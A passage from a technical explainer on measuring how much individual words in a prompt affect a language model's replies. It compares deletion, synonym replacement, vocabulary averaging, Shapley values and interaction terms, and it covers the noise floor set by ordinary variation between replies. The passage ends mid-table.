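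The filter affects some words more than others. Deleting "deep" leaves "Take a breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which is good English, so the deletion counts toward the average for "deep". The filter removes the deletion of "breath" because "Take a deep and work on this problem" is ungrammatical. The two scores therefore average different mixtures of deletions and substitutions. If deletions tend to change more answers than substitutions do, words that can be deleted grammatically will score higher than words that can't, even when the model depends equally on both.

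A deletion that passes the filter still has little weight in the ZIP score. Suppose a word has nine variants, one deletion and eight substitutes. If the deletion changes 45% of answers and each substitute changes 5%, the ZIP score is (45 + 8 × 5) / 9, or about 9.4%. A leave-one-out test would give the word 45%. ZIP is therefore mainly a replacement score, and a low value doesn't show that a developer could safely remove the word.

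### What the experiments found

Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested seven instructions on four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 2, using 150 items from each dataset and a temperature of 0.5. The tasks included mathematics, translation and a task from Big Bench, a large collection of tests from many research groups. All four models are now old, and the scores for phrases about reasoning may not carry over to newer models.

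The method takes many more calls than deletion alone. A ten-word instruction with nine variants per word has 90 altered versions and one original. Running all 91 on 150 questions, with one reply per question, takes 13,650 calls, compared with 1,650 for a leave-one-out test. At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices and reply lengths used earlier, the test would cost about $284, and five replies per question would raise that to about $1,420.

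On mathematics, "step-by-step" scored higher than "think". On the Big Bench task, "think" scored highest on GPT-4o mini and Llama 2 but not on the other two models. The answer to the question in the paper's title, "Think or Step-by-Step?", therefore depends on the task and the model, and a developer can't assume that a word's score on one task or model will hold on another.

The hyphens also affect this comparison because they let GPT-4 propose substitutes for the whole phrase, such as "gradually" or "methodically". In the unhyphenated version that Kojima and colleagues used, GPT-4 would have to propose synonyms for "by" and for each "step" separately. Most of the resulting phrases would be unnatural, and none of the three scores would apply to the whole phrase.

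Nouns made up between 47.4% and 65.9% of the words whose scores passed the researchers' significance test. The meaning of that share depends on how common nouns are in the instructions. "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" has two nouns among its ten words, and "Let's think step-by-step" has none. If the other instructions are similar, nouns are heavily over-represented among the significant words. The models could depend more on nouns, which often name the things an instruction is about. The substitutes could also explain the result, since replacing "problem" with a related noun may change the meaning of a sentence more than replacing "on" with another preposition.

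### Changed answers can be better answers

Like any flip rate, ZIP counts all changed answers alike and can't tell help from harm. A change in the instruction can turn a right answer into a wrong one, a wrong answer into a right one, or a wrong answer into a different wrong one. Call the shares of questions in these three groups *h*, *g* and *u*:

$$\text{flip rate} = h + g + u, \qquad \text{change in accuracy} = g - h$$

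ZIP gives two words the same score if they have the same flip rate, even if one improves accuracy and the other lowers it. Suppose that 30 of 150 answers change for each word, a flip rate of 20%. If 24 of the first word's changes are from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 12 percentage points, so the original word was useful. If 6 of the second word's changes are from right to wrong, 18 from wrong to right and 6 from one wrong answer to another, accuracy rises by 8 points, and the developer would do better without that word.

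Gohari Sadr and colleagues give an example of this themselves. On one item from AQUA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, the model answered incorrectly with the full instruction but correctly when "step-by-step" was deleted. A single item at a temperature of 0.5 is weak evidence that the phrase was harmful, because the answer might have changed anyway on a second try. But it shows that some of the disagreement behind a high score can be improvement.

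The number of possible answers also affects a word's score. On a yes-or-no task, *u* is always zero because each question has only one wrong answer. Two models guessing at random would disagree 50% of the time on a yes-or-no task and 80% of the time on a task with five options. A word can therefore score higher on one dataset than on another partly because the first has more wrong options per question. Comparing two words on the same dataset avoids this problem.

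A tester can get the missing information without more calls. Where the correct answers are known, the tester only has to report *h*, *g* and *u* separately for each word. Translations have no single correct answer, so the tester would have to grade both versions for quality, for example by comparing each with a human translation.

### Replacing a word with its nearest neighbours

In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) use only replacement and try to make each change as small as possible. They want to audit models in fields such as law and medicine. For example, a model's legal advice should depend on the alleged crime but not on the name of the accused. If replacing the name with a similar one changes the advice, the auditor has a reason to investigate.

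Their definition of sensitivity comes from calculus. Let *S*(*x*) be the distribution of replies to a prompt *x*, *δt*ᵢ a small change to the token in position *i*, and *ω* a measure of the distance between two distributions. The token's sensitivity is the change in the replies divided by the size of the change in the token, as the latter shrinks to zero:

$$\text{Sensitivity}(t_i) = \lim_{\|\delta t_i\| \to 0} \frac{\omega\left( S(x),\; S(x_{[t_i \leftarrow t_i + \delta t_i]}) \right)}{\|\delta t_i\|}$$

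It is impossible to take this limit with words, because no word lies between "senior" and the word closest to it. Rauba and colleagues therefore use the smallest step that the vocabulary allows. They replace the word with each of its nearest neighbours in an embedding, a set of word vectors in which words with similar meanings are close together. They measure how much the meaning of the replies changes with each replacement and average the results. If a word occurs more than once in the prompt, they also average over its positions, so a word that matters in one place but not in another gets a middling score.

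In their experiments, however, GPT-4 wrote the substitutes. Rauba and colleagues asked it for synonyms because these worked better than neighbours from word2vec, a collection of word vectors like GloVe. For a short text about an executive accused of insider trading, the published list includes these:

| Original | Substitutes |
|---|---|
| senior | top-tier, high-ranking, upper-level |
| trading | dealing, stock-jobbing, market manipulation |
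| innocence | guiltlessness, blamelessness, purity |
| his | their, its, her |
| is | exists, stands, remains, constitutes |
| full stop | comma, exclamation mark, nothing |

The changes differ greatly in size. "High-ranking executive" means nearly the same as "senior executive". "Market manipulation" is a different kind of offence from insider trading, so a careful legal adviser should respond differently to it. "A senior executive exists accused" is ungrammatical, so that replacement loses its main advantage over deletion. Replacing the full stop with nothing is a deletion.

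The definition divides the change in the replies by the size of the change in the word, but the published algorithm omits this division. Suppose replacing "senior" moves the word by 0.1 and the replies by 0.02, while replacing "trading" moves the word by 0.4 and the replies by 0.04. Under the definition, the model is twice as sensitive to "senior" (0.2 against 0.1), but the algorithm ranks "trading" first (0.04 against 0.02). The algorithm will therefore tend to score words without close synonyms too high. In a contract that Rauba and colleagues use as an example, "California" is among the words that most influence the replies. A place name has few true synonyms, and a contract under another state's law may call for different advice.

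The rankings of words also varied widely between models. Rauba and colleagues compared seven models using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Correlations for the 21 pairs ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, with an average of about 0.15. They mention GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as a pair with higher agreement, but that pair's correlation was 0.14, which is about average. Several of the other models were very small, and one was built to write prompts for an image generator, so some disagreement is unsurprising. Still, an auditor who tests one model learns little about which words affect another.

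A nearest-neighbour score measures how much the replies depend on which of several near-synonyms the writer chose. A high score is usually a warning, since a model that gives different medical advice for "swelling" and "puffiness" is fragile. A low score can mean either that the word has no effect on the replies or that its synonyms have the same effect. In the invented example in the previous section, deleting "briefly" made replies 40 words longer. If "concisely" has the same effect as "briefly", swapping them changes nothing, and "briefly" scores close to zero even though it affects length more than most words in the sentence.

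### Averaging over every token that could fill the slot

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, published in May 2026, describes a method that uses every token in the model's vocabulary as a possible substitute for a word, so no tester or second model has to propose a list. Each substitute takes the word's place in the prompt and is weighted by how well it fits the rest of the prompt.

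Let *r* be a saved reply to the full prompt *s*, and let *s*ᵢ→ᵥ be the prompt with token *v* in position *i*. The score compares the probability of the reply under the actual prompt with its average probability when the slot is open:

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid s)}{\sum_{v} B_i(v) \, P(r \mid s_{i \to v})}$$

The weight *B*ᵢ(*v*) is the probability that token *v* stands in position *i*, given all the other tokens of the prompt. A language model doesn't report this directly, because it predicts each token only from the ones before it. Bayes' rule, which reverses conditional probabilities, supplies what is missing:

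$$B_i(v) = \frac{P(v \mid s_{<i}) \; P(s_{>i} \mid s_{<i}, v)}{\sum_{u} P(u \mid s_{<i}) \; P(s_{>i} \mid s_{<i}, u)}$$

Here *s*₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the prompt before the slot and *s*₍>ᵢ₎ is the part after it. In "Let's … step-by-step", the word "see" may be likely to follow "Let's". But "step-by-step" is unlikely to follow "Let's see", so the second factor reduces the weight of "see".

Suppose for simplicity that only three words fit the slot, with these invented probabilities:

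| Word in the slot | Weight | Probability of the saved reply |
|---|---|---|
| think | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| go | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| work | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The average probability of the reply is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.066. With "think" in the slot, the reply is 0.10 / 0.066, or about 1.5, times as probable as that average. The word's score is the natural logarithm of this ratio, 0.42.

The original word is one of the candidates in the average, which puts a ceiling on its score. The denominator can't be smaller than the original word's own contribution, *B*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ) × *P*(*r* | *s*), so

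$$A_i \le -\log B_i(s_i)$$

With a weight of 0.5, "think" can score at most 0.69. If the rest of the sentence made "think" 95% certain, the limit would be 0.05, however strongly the reply depended on it. A word that can be guessed from the rest of the sentence therefore scores close to zero or below. Deletion can score such words very differently. Deleting "to" from "Explain how to solve this" damages the sentence and may change the reply, but "to" has a weight close to 1 in its slot, so averaging scores it close to zero or below.

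This ceiling partly explains why, in most of the eight models tested, tokens with scores near zero were also ones for which the model predicted few plausible alternatives. The researchers take this pattern as a sign that a model has learned the distribution of its training text well. The two oldest models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, were exceptions. For some of their near-zero tokens, they gave almost any other token as a plausible alternative. The formula doesn't force such tokens to score near zero, since a token with many alternatives can score high.

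Unlike synonym replacement, averaging also meets Covert and colleagues' condition that the result after removal must not depend on the removed part. The weights come only from the other tokens, so the denominator would be the same if the slot had originally held "go".

### When the score is negative

A negative score means the saved reply would have been more probable, on average, with other tokens in the slot. One test prompt had a "Passage" about NASA's Cassini probe, followed by a question about its launch date. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's tokenizer splits "Passage" into the tokens "Pass" and "age", and "age" had a negative score. The model gave more weight to "entence", the ending of "Sentence".

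When the researchers changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the model stated clearly that the answer was 1997. Before the change, it had given the year amid stray quotation marks. The nonsense word "Passentence" had the same effect as "Sentence". The score had pointed to a useful edit, which a deletion score could not have done because deletion doesn't compare alternatives. However, this was only one prompt on one small model, and only the form of the reply improved, since the date was right both times.

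The example also shows a difficulty with multi-token words. The method replaces one token at a time and leaves the rest of the word in place, so it doesn't score "Passage" as a whole. Scoring a two-token word would require averaging over every pair of tokens, which is about 2.5 billion pairs for GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Most models split "step-by-step" into at least three tokens, so the method can't easily determine whether that phrase matters more than "think".

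### What averaging costs and how well it works

Replacing even single tokens takes a lot of computation. For a ten-token instruction and GPT-2's vocabulary, the method must compute the probability of the reply under 50,257 prompts for each token slot, or more than half a million in all. Newer models often have larger vocabularies. The researchers used an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. They suggest that a future version could include only the most probable tokens in each slot.

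They also found that repeating a calculation could give slightly different log-probabilities, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time and round the results differently. They forced the processors to use a fixed order, which slowed the computation further.

The test covered seven prompts and eight models of 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters, all tiny by current standards. On six of the models, the researchers compared the method with five others, including occlusion, which masks or replaces tokens, and ReAgent, which replaces them with plausible alternatives and measures how much the reply's probability drops. In one comparison, they removed the highest-scoring tokens step by step and recorded how quickly the reply's probability fell. In most cases the new method did better than the others or about as well.

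That comparison favors methods that define importance through replacement over those that define it through masking, because the researchers removed tokens by replacing them. The replacement method's result is also modest, since it did about as well as methods that need much less computation, although it has no settings for a tester to choose and the other methods all do.

Someone testing a closed model can't use the method, because it needs log-probabilities for both the saved reply and the words of the prompt. Chat models may also be poor at estimating what a user might have written in the slot, because developers often train them to predict the assistant's replies but not the user's messages.

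A tester could approximate the method by using an open model to generate, say, 20 words for the slot with their probabilities, sending each altered instruction to the closed model, and averaging a score of the output text, such as its length, weighted by those probabilities. The result would show how the closed model responds to words that are plausible under the open model, so it would depend on which open model the tester chose.

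### The question behind each replacement

Deletion and different kinds of replacement can give opposite results for the same word without any of them being wrong. For example, suppose the instruction "Answer in French" is sent with questions in English, and the outcome measured is the language of the reply. The third column shows the expected result for a competent model.

| Change to "French" | Instruction sent | Expected language | Question it answers |
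|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Answer in | English | What happens if the writer leaves the word out? |
| Synonym or nearest neighbour | Answer in français | French | Does the exact wording matter if the meaning stays the same? |
| Related word | Answer in German | German | Does the model respond to this meaning in particular? |
| Average over all tokens | Answer in German, detail, English… | Mixed | How much does this word contribute beyond what the rest of the sentence implies? |

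Replacing "French" with a synonym gives it a score of zero, and replacing it with a related word gives it the highest possible score. ZIP averages over both, so the score would be about 50% with four synonyms and four related words, and about 25% with six synonyms and two related words. The score would differ only because GPT-4 wrote a different list, with no change in the model being tested. The similarity filter can also shift the score, because it is more likely to discard "German", which is further from the original meaning than "français".

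Reporting a separate average for each kind of change would solve this and require no new replies from the model. It would also help a developer decide how to edit "step-by-step". If deleting the phrase changes the answers but replacing it with synonyms does not, the developer can reword it but should not cut it. If synonyms change the answers as much as deletion does, the exact phrase matters, perhaps because it appeared so often in the training data.

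All these methods still change one word at a time. If either "think" or "step-by-step" is enough to make a model show its working, replacing or deleting one leaves the other in place, so both words can score close to zero.

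## The view that words act together and cannot be scored one at a time

Some researchers hold that deleting or replacing one word at a time isn't enough. They instead test many combinations of words, or search for a group of words that matters as a whole.

### A two-word example

Take "Let's think step-by-step", keep "Let's" in place throughout, and let the outcome be 1 if the model shows its working and 0 if it doesn't. Two imaginary models respond as follows:

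| Words kept | Model 1: either word is enough | Model 2: both words are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| "think" | 1 | 0 |
| "step-by-step" | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Here *A* and *B* are the two words, and *v*(*S*) is the outcome when the instruction contains only the words in the set *S*. The leave-one-out score of *A* is *v*(*AB*) − *v*(*B*). In Model 1 the words are redundant, so each scores 1 − 1 = 0, although deleting both destroys the behaviour. In Model 2 each word scores 1 − 0 = 1, so the scores add up to 2, although the whole effect is only 1.

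The Shapley value corrects the total. It averages the effect of adding *A* to nothing and the effect of adding *A* when *B* is already there:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(A) - v(\emptyset)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(AB) - v(B)\right]$$

For Model 1 this gives ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½, and for Model 2 it gives ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½. *B* gets the same value, so the two values add up to 1 in both models. The Shapley values are identical even though a developer can cut one word without harm in Model 1 and neither word in Model 2.

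An interaction term separates the two models:

$$I_{AB} = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\emptyset)$$

The interaction between two words is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when either word is enough, and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 when both are necessary. It is 0 when each word adds the same amount with or without the other. With two words, the Shapley value equals the leave-one-out score minus half the interaction, so a tester who reports the leave-one-out scores and the interaction does not need to report Shapley values separately.

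The interaction also depends on the scale of the outcome measure. Suppose a model answers 50% of questions correctly with neither of two words, 88% with either one and 98% with both. In accuracy, the interaction is 98 − 88 − 88 + 50 = −28 points, which looks like redundancy. In log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), each word adds about 2 whether or not the other is present, and the interaction is close to zero. The second word adds less accuracy only because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

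### The "long story" suffix

Hackmann and colleagues masked single words and found that the suffix "Respond in the form of a long story" usually affected the length of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies more than the highest-scoring word in it did. They suggest that "long" and "story" both lengthen replies and that this effect requires the full suffix.

The second half of that explanation doesn't fit the scores well. If both words were necessary, masking either one would remove the whole effect, and the highest word score would equal the effect of the suffix. The following invented numbers show three ways in which "long" and "story" could together add 200 words to a reply:

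| How the words combine | "long" alone adds | "story" alone adds | Highest leave-one-out score | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | 120 | 80 | 120 | 0 |
| Both necessary | 0 | 0 | 200 | +200 |
| Partly redundant | 150 | 150 | 50 | −100 |

A highest score below 200 is consistent with either separate effects or partial redundancy. The published result is therefore evidence that one word's score can understate a suffix's effect, but the words may not interact. Masking "long" and "story" together would help to show whether they do, and Hackmann and colleagues recommend research on masking several words at once. The test would also need to keep the signs of the differences, because absolute values can't be combined into an interaction term.

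Gohari Sadr and colleagues state that their ZIP score "does not account for the interdependencies and contextual relationships between words", and call this a necessary simplification. When they tested "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information in the problem description" on the algebra questions of AQUA-RAT with GPT-4o mini, the top three words had nearly equal scores: 30.71 for "description", 30.42 for "ignore" and 30.30 for "irrelevant". These scores don't show whether the three words form a single request that fails when any of them changes, or whether each affects different questions. Ordinary variation between replies could also account for much of each score.

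### Shapley values for longer instructions

For an instruction with a set *N* of *n* words, the Shapley value of word *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

The fraction is the share of all orderings of the words in which exactly the words in *S* come before *i*. With three words, adding *i* to the empty instruction has a weight of 1/3, adding it to either of the other words alone 1/6, and adding it to both 1/3. The values of all the words add up to the difference between the full instruction and the empty one.

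Ten words have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, and each additional word doubles that number. With 150 questions and five replies each, the test takes 768,000 calls, compared with 8,250 for leave-one-out scores. At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices and reply lengths used earlier, it costs about $16,000 instead of $172.

A tester who uses Shapley values still has to decide whether to delete words or replace them. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Sarpong and Commey write that the most consequential choice in Shapley methods is often how to define *v*(*S*), which determines what it means for a part of the input to be absent. A tester can replace the missing words without regard to the remaining ones, or with words that are likely given the remaining ones. The two approaches agree only when the parts of the input are statistically independent, which the words of a sentence aren't.

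*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) reduces the computation by testing only some subsets of tokens. It tests every version of the prompt that lacks exactly one token, plus a random sample of the other versions. It then compares the model's reply to each version with the original reply, using word counts that give more weight to rarer words. A token's score is the average similarity for the versions that contain it, minus the average for the versions that don't.

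This difference gives every tested version the same weight, so it isn't quite the Shapley value, even when the sample covers all the subsets. In that case, it is essentially the Banzhaf value, a related quantity from game theory. If a behaviour requires three words together, each word has a Banzhaf value of 1/4 and a Shapley value of 1/3, although TokenSHAP rescales its scores at the end.

Without any random subsets, TokenSHAP ranks tokens exactly as leave-one-out scoring does, so two redundant words still look unimportant. In Horovicz and Goldshmidt's comparison with fully computed values, random subsets began to clearly improve the estimates when the sample reached about 40% of all subsets. For ten words, that would be roughly 409 versions of the instruction, so sampling reduces computation much less than it seems to at first.

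The TokenSHAP paper also inserted random words into prompts and checked whether these scored lower than the real words. The average gap between real and inserted words was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 for a language model asked to rate the words, and 0.017 for randomly assigned scores. Random scores can't distinguish real words from inserted ones, so about half of TokenSHAP's gap may not come from distinguishing them either.

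### Fitting a linear model to random deletions

Another way to avoid testing every subset of words is to delete words at random many times and fit a simple formula to the results. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, works this way. Gohari Sadr and colleagues used it as a baseline for ZIP, with 50 altered versions of each prompt. ZIP picked out the key word in simple test prompts more often than LIME did.

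Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, apply the same idea to documents in a prompt. They save the model's reply, delete a random selection of sentences, and compute the probability *p* of the saved reply under the shortened prompt. After repeating this with other random selections, they fit

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_n z_n$$

Here *z*ᵢ is 1 if the prompt contains sentence *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and the fitted weight *w*ᵢ is the sentence's score. The formula predicts log-odds because a straight-line formula for the probability itself can give impossible values below 0 or above 1. The fitting procedure, called LASSO, sets small weights to zero. Since a statement in a reply often depends on only a few sentences, 32 random deletions were enough for one prompt with 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out scoring would have needed 98 deletions.

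Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on single words using Llama-3-8B and DROP, a set of questions about paragraphs. The word scores predicted the effects of new deletions less accurately than sentence scores had on other datasets. The researchers suggest this may be because a statement depends on many words, or because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. Both explanations would apply to a short instruction, in which almost every word serves a purpose.

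In the two-word example, a linear formula misses the interaction between the words. Fitted to all four versions, it gives each word a weight of ½ in both models, just like the Shapley value, but every prediction is wrong by 0.25. Adding a term *w*₁₂*z*₁*z*₂ removes the errors, with a weight of −1 for Model 1 and +1 for Model 2. A tester who uses LIME or ContextCite should therefore check how well the formula predicts versions that weren't part of the fit. Liaw and colleagues likewise warn that such approximations can fail when parts of a prompt interact.

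### Searching for a set of words

Some methods look for the group of words that matters most, without scoring each word separately. Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *XPrompt*, give the example "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". Deleting either "doctor" or "patient" changes the story little, because the remaining word suggests the missing one. They report that scoring words one at a time can rank "his" above both.

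Their method, joint prompt attribution, looks for the *k* tokens whose removal most reduces the probability of the original reply *r*:

$$\max_{|R| = k} \left[ P(r \mid p) - P(r \mid p \text{ without } R) \right]$$

A 50-token prompt has 19,600 possible sets of *k* = 3 tokens, so the researchers search instead of testing them all. They compute a gradient for every token once and start with the *k* tokens that have the largest gradients. They then repeatedly swap a token in the set for one outside it, using the gradients to guide a random choice, and keep the swap if it makes the original reply less probable.

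Chang and colleagues compared the sets of tokens they found with the three tokens that scored highest individually in Captum, a software library for explaining models. The table shows results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, giving the probability of the original reply after masking as a fraction of its probability before. Lower numbers mean the masked tokens mattered more.

| Dataset | Three random tokens | Top three single scores | Joint search |
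|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.842 | 0.602 | 0.549 |
| News summaries | 0.944 | 0.910 | 0.604 |
| Mental health questions | 0.958 | 0.760 | 0.710 |

The joint search did better on all three datasets, but by a wide margin only on the news texts. On Alpaca, whose prompts are the most like short instructions, scoring words one at a time already gave most of the reduction. The comparison also favours the joint search because it directly minimises the quantity reported in the table. However, the joint search also did better on measures of how much newly written replies changed, which it does not optimise directly.

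The reported running times were about 15 seconds for the joint search and between 1,170 and 1,807 seconds for Captum. This gap is little evidence that leave-one-out scoring is slow in general. Chang and colleagues attribute Captum's slowness to rewriting the output repeatedly, whereas scoring a saved reply needs only one probability calculation per deleted token.

Joint prompt attribution requires gradients and the probability of the saved reply, so it doesn't work on a black-box model. For a ten-word instruction, a tester could instead try all 45 pairs or all 120 sets of three. Finding the set with the largest effect still wouldn't show whether its words are redundant or need one another, and the tester has to choose the set size, *k*, beforehand.

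### Interactions in recent experiments

The interaction term extends to groups of any size. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, define the effect of a group *S* as

$$I_S = \sum_{R \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |R|} \, v(R)$$

For two words, this is the formula given earlier. In "He is a green hand", the pair "green" and "hand" has an effect of its own because together the words mean "beginner". The effects of all the groups, including single words, add up exactly to the difference between the model's output on the full text and on the empty one. In Model 1, the effects are 1 for each single word and −1 for the pair. In Model 2, they are 0 for each single word and 1 for the pair.

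Qin and colleagues computed these effects for 50 open models on multiple-choice questions. They scored the words of the questions and options while treating the surrounding template as fixed, so the study doesn't measure interactions within an instruction. But it shows that a small edit to the template can change the interactions among the scored words. On a question about which of four animals does not lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template turned the model's answer from right to wrong. The effect of "lay" and "eggs" together barely moved, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" together fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

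The measure of instability runs from 0, when the stronger interactions are identical under two templates, to 2. The 50 models scored between 1.27 and 1.75. Even a score of 1.27 is equivalent to every effect changing more than fourfold. Effects involving few words were more stable than those involving many. A strong interaction found with one template may therefore be absent with another, especially if it involves many words.

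*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly how much a tester gains by including interactions. The method masks random subsets of an input, records the model's outputs, trains a set of decision trees to predict those outputs, and reads the interactions from the trees. In tests on reviews, questions about texts, and captioned images, it reproduced the models' outputs about 15–25% more faithfully than a linear formula did. Terms for single words or sentences therefore seem to have accounted for most, but far from all, of what the method could predict.

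An earlier method, SPEX, needs about 20,000 model runs to find interactions of up to five parts in an input with 100 parts. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many for equally faithful results. It saves runs because strong effects tend to be nested. When a large group had one of the strongest effects, the smaller groups made by leaving out one member usually did too, on average more than 80% of the time in two of the tasks. These savings matter for long documents. Many instructions are short enough for methods that list every interaction, which work up to about 20 parts, if the tester can pay for the model calls.

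Interactions can also have a direction. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) describes a medical prompt to Google's Gemma 3 in which "embolism" made "pulmonary" more important, but "pulmonary" made "embolism" less important. The term *I*ₐᵦ can't show this difference because it gives only one number for each pair. In a prompt about a vegan recipe, "honey" and "butter" had a strong interaction. These are only two examples, and the scores come from the model's internal values, so they can't be computed for a closed model.

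### Testing pairs and phrases instead

Defenders of simpler tests can reply that a few extra deletions reveal many of these effects. Let *L*ᵢ and *L*ⱼ be the leave-one-out scores of two words and *D*ᵢⱼ the drop in the outcome when both are missing. The interaction, with all the other words in place, is

$$J_{ij} = L_i + L_j - D_{ij}$$

For Model 1 this is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and for Model 2 it is 1 + 1 − 1 = +1. A tester who already has the leave-one-out scores needs only one new version for each pair. The costs for a ten-word instruction, with 150 questions, five replies each and the same prices as before, are:

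| Test | Versions | Calls | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 11 | 8,250 | $172 |
| Single words and neighbouring pairs | 20 | 15,000 | $312 |
| Single words and all pairs | 56 | 42,000 | $874 |
| All subsets | 1,024 | 768,000 | $16,000 |

Pairing only the words that scored high alone would save money but miss redundant words, which score zero alone. Words with similar meanings are better candidates for pairing. Testing pairs can also miss redundancy among three words. In "Give a short, brief, concise answer", deleting any two of the adjectives leaves the third, so every single score and every pair interaction could be zero, and only deleting all three would reveal their effect.

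Words that act together can be scored as one phrase. "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" divides into "Take a deep breath and", "work on this problem" and "step-by-step". Three phrases have only eight subsets, so computing exact Shapley values and every interaction between the phrases takes 6,000 calls, or about $125, which is less than leave-one-out scoring of the ten words would take. Qin and colleagues also merged related words into phrases to reduce computation in some of their experiments, and their main conclusions about the models stayed the same.

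Scoring phrases loses detail, since a phrase score doesn't show whether "deep" contributes anything to "Take a deep breath". The tester also has to choose the phrases, and a poor division can hide an interaction between words inside one of them. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* argues for scoring whole sentences, on the grounds that a word is ambiguous outside its sentence. A one-sentence instruction would then get only one score.

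Joint methods also send the model many more damaged sentences. Of the 1,024 versions of a ten-word instruction, 638 lack at least half the words. One of them is "a breath on problem", which no developer would send. A word's Shapley value gives a weight of only 1/10 to the comparison between the full instruction and the version missing just that word. The rest of the weight goes to comparisons between versions that lack other words as well. Someone who doubts that "Explain your briefly" is a fair test of the word "answer" has more reason to doubt a score based mostly on fragments.

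## Is the change larger than the model's ordinary variation?

A removal score compares replies to two prompts, but a language model can give different replies to the same prompt. Some of the measured change would occur even if the tester had changed nothing. The noise floor is the score a word would get if removing it had no effect. For flip rates and absolute differences, this floor is above zero and can make up most of the score.

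### Why the same prompt gives different replies

The main cause of ordinary variation is the random choice of tokens, because one different token early in a reply can change everything after it. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, ran eight frontier models ten times per question at their default settings, because the interfaces had no common temperature control. In one test, they gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 customer comments each time and asked for lists such as the top five reasons for feedback. On average, about 24% of the themes in two lists matched. The researchers matched themes by the similarity of their names, so they may have counted some reworded themes as different.

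Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, its output can vary because computers round the results of arithmetic, which makes the order of additions matter. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding wipes out the 0.1, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference in the last digit can decide which one the model picks.

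The order of additions depends partly on other users. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the size of the batch can change how the server groups the additions. Thinking Machines Lab argued in September 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025) that varying batch sizes are the main reason nearly all hosted models are non-deterministic. According to a summary on OpenAI's forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different replies. With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. The problem persists in ordinary use, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes it as large enough to invalidate benchmark results when researchers ignore it.

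Log-probabilities also vary between runs. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions alongside different sets of other questions on four open models and recorded the probability of each token. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably between runs, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. A score based on the log-probability of a saved reply therefore has a noise floor too, though probably a much lower one than a score based on newly sampled replies. A tester can check this by computing the same log-probability several times.

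*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that companies may also update a model without changing its name. A tester who collects all the replies to the original instruction on Monday and all the replies to the altered one on Friday could mistake an update for the effect of a word. Alternating between the two versions avoids this.

Rewording a prompt can change a model's output more than rerunning the same prompt does. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes models that chose nearly the same 20 genes each time they received one prompt, but a very different set when the wording changed slightly. The two prompts also differed a little in emphasis, so some of the change may have been a reasonable response to the new request.

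### The noise floor of a flip rate

Suppose a model answers a question with A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. Two runs agree if both give A, with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, or both give B, with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. They disagree the remaining 32% of the time, so a word with no effect would have a flip rate of 32% on this question. If *p*ₖ is the probability of answer *k*, the floor is

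$$F_0 = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

The floor for a set of questions is the average of this quantity over those questions. It is zero only if, for each question, the model gives the same answer every time.

Now let deleting a word change the probabilities from *p*ₖ to *q*ₖ. The expected flip rate becomes 1 − Σ*p*ₖ*q*ₖ. Subtracting the original instruction's floor from this isn't quite right, because the deletion can also make the model's answers more or less variable. The correct amount to subtract is the average of the two floors, one for each version of the instruction:

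$$\left(1 - \sum_k p_k q_k\right) - \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(1 - \sum_k p_k^2\right) + \left(1 - \sum_k q_k^2\right)\right] = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

The right side is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise. The table below applies the formula to the example, in which the model answers A 80% of the time under the full instruction.

| Share of A after deletion | Flip rate | Average floor | Corrected flip rate |
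|---|---|---|---|
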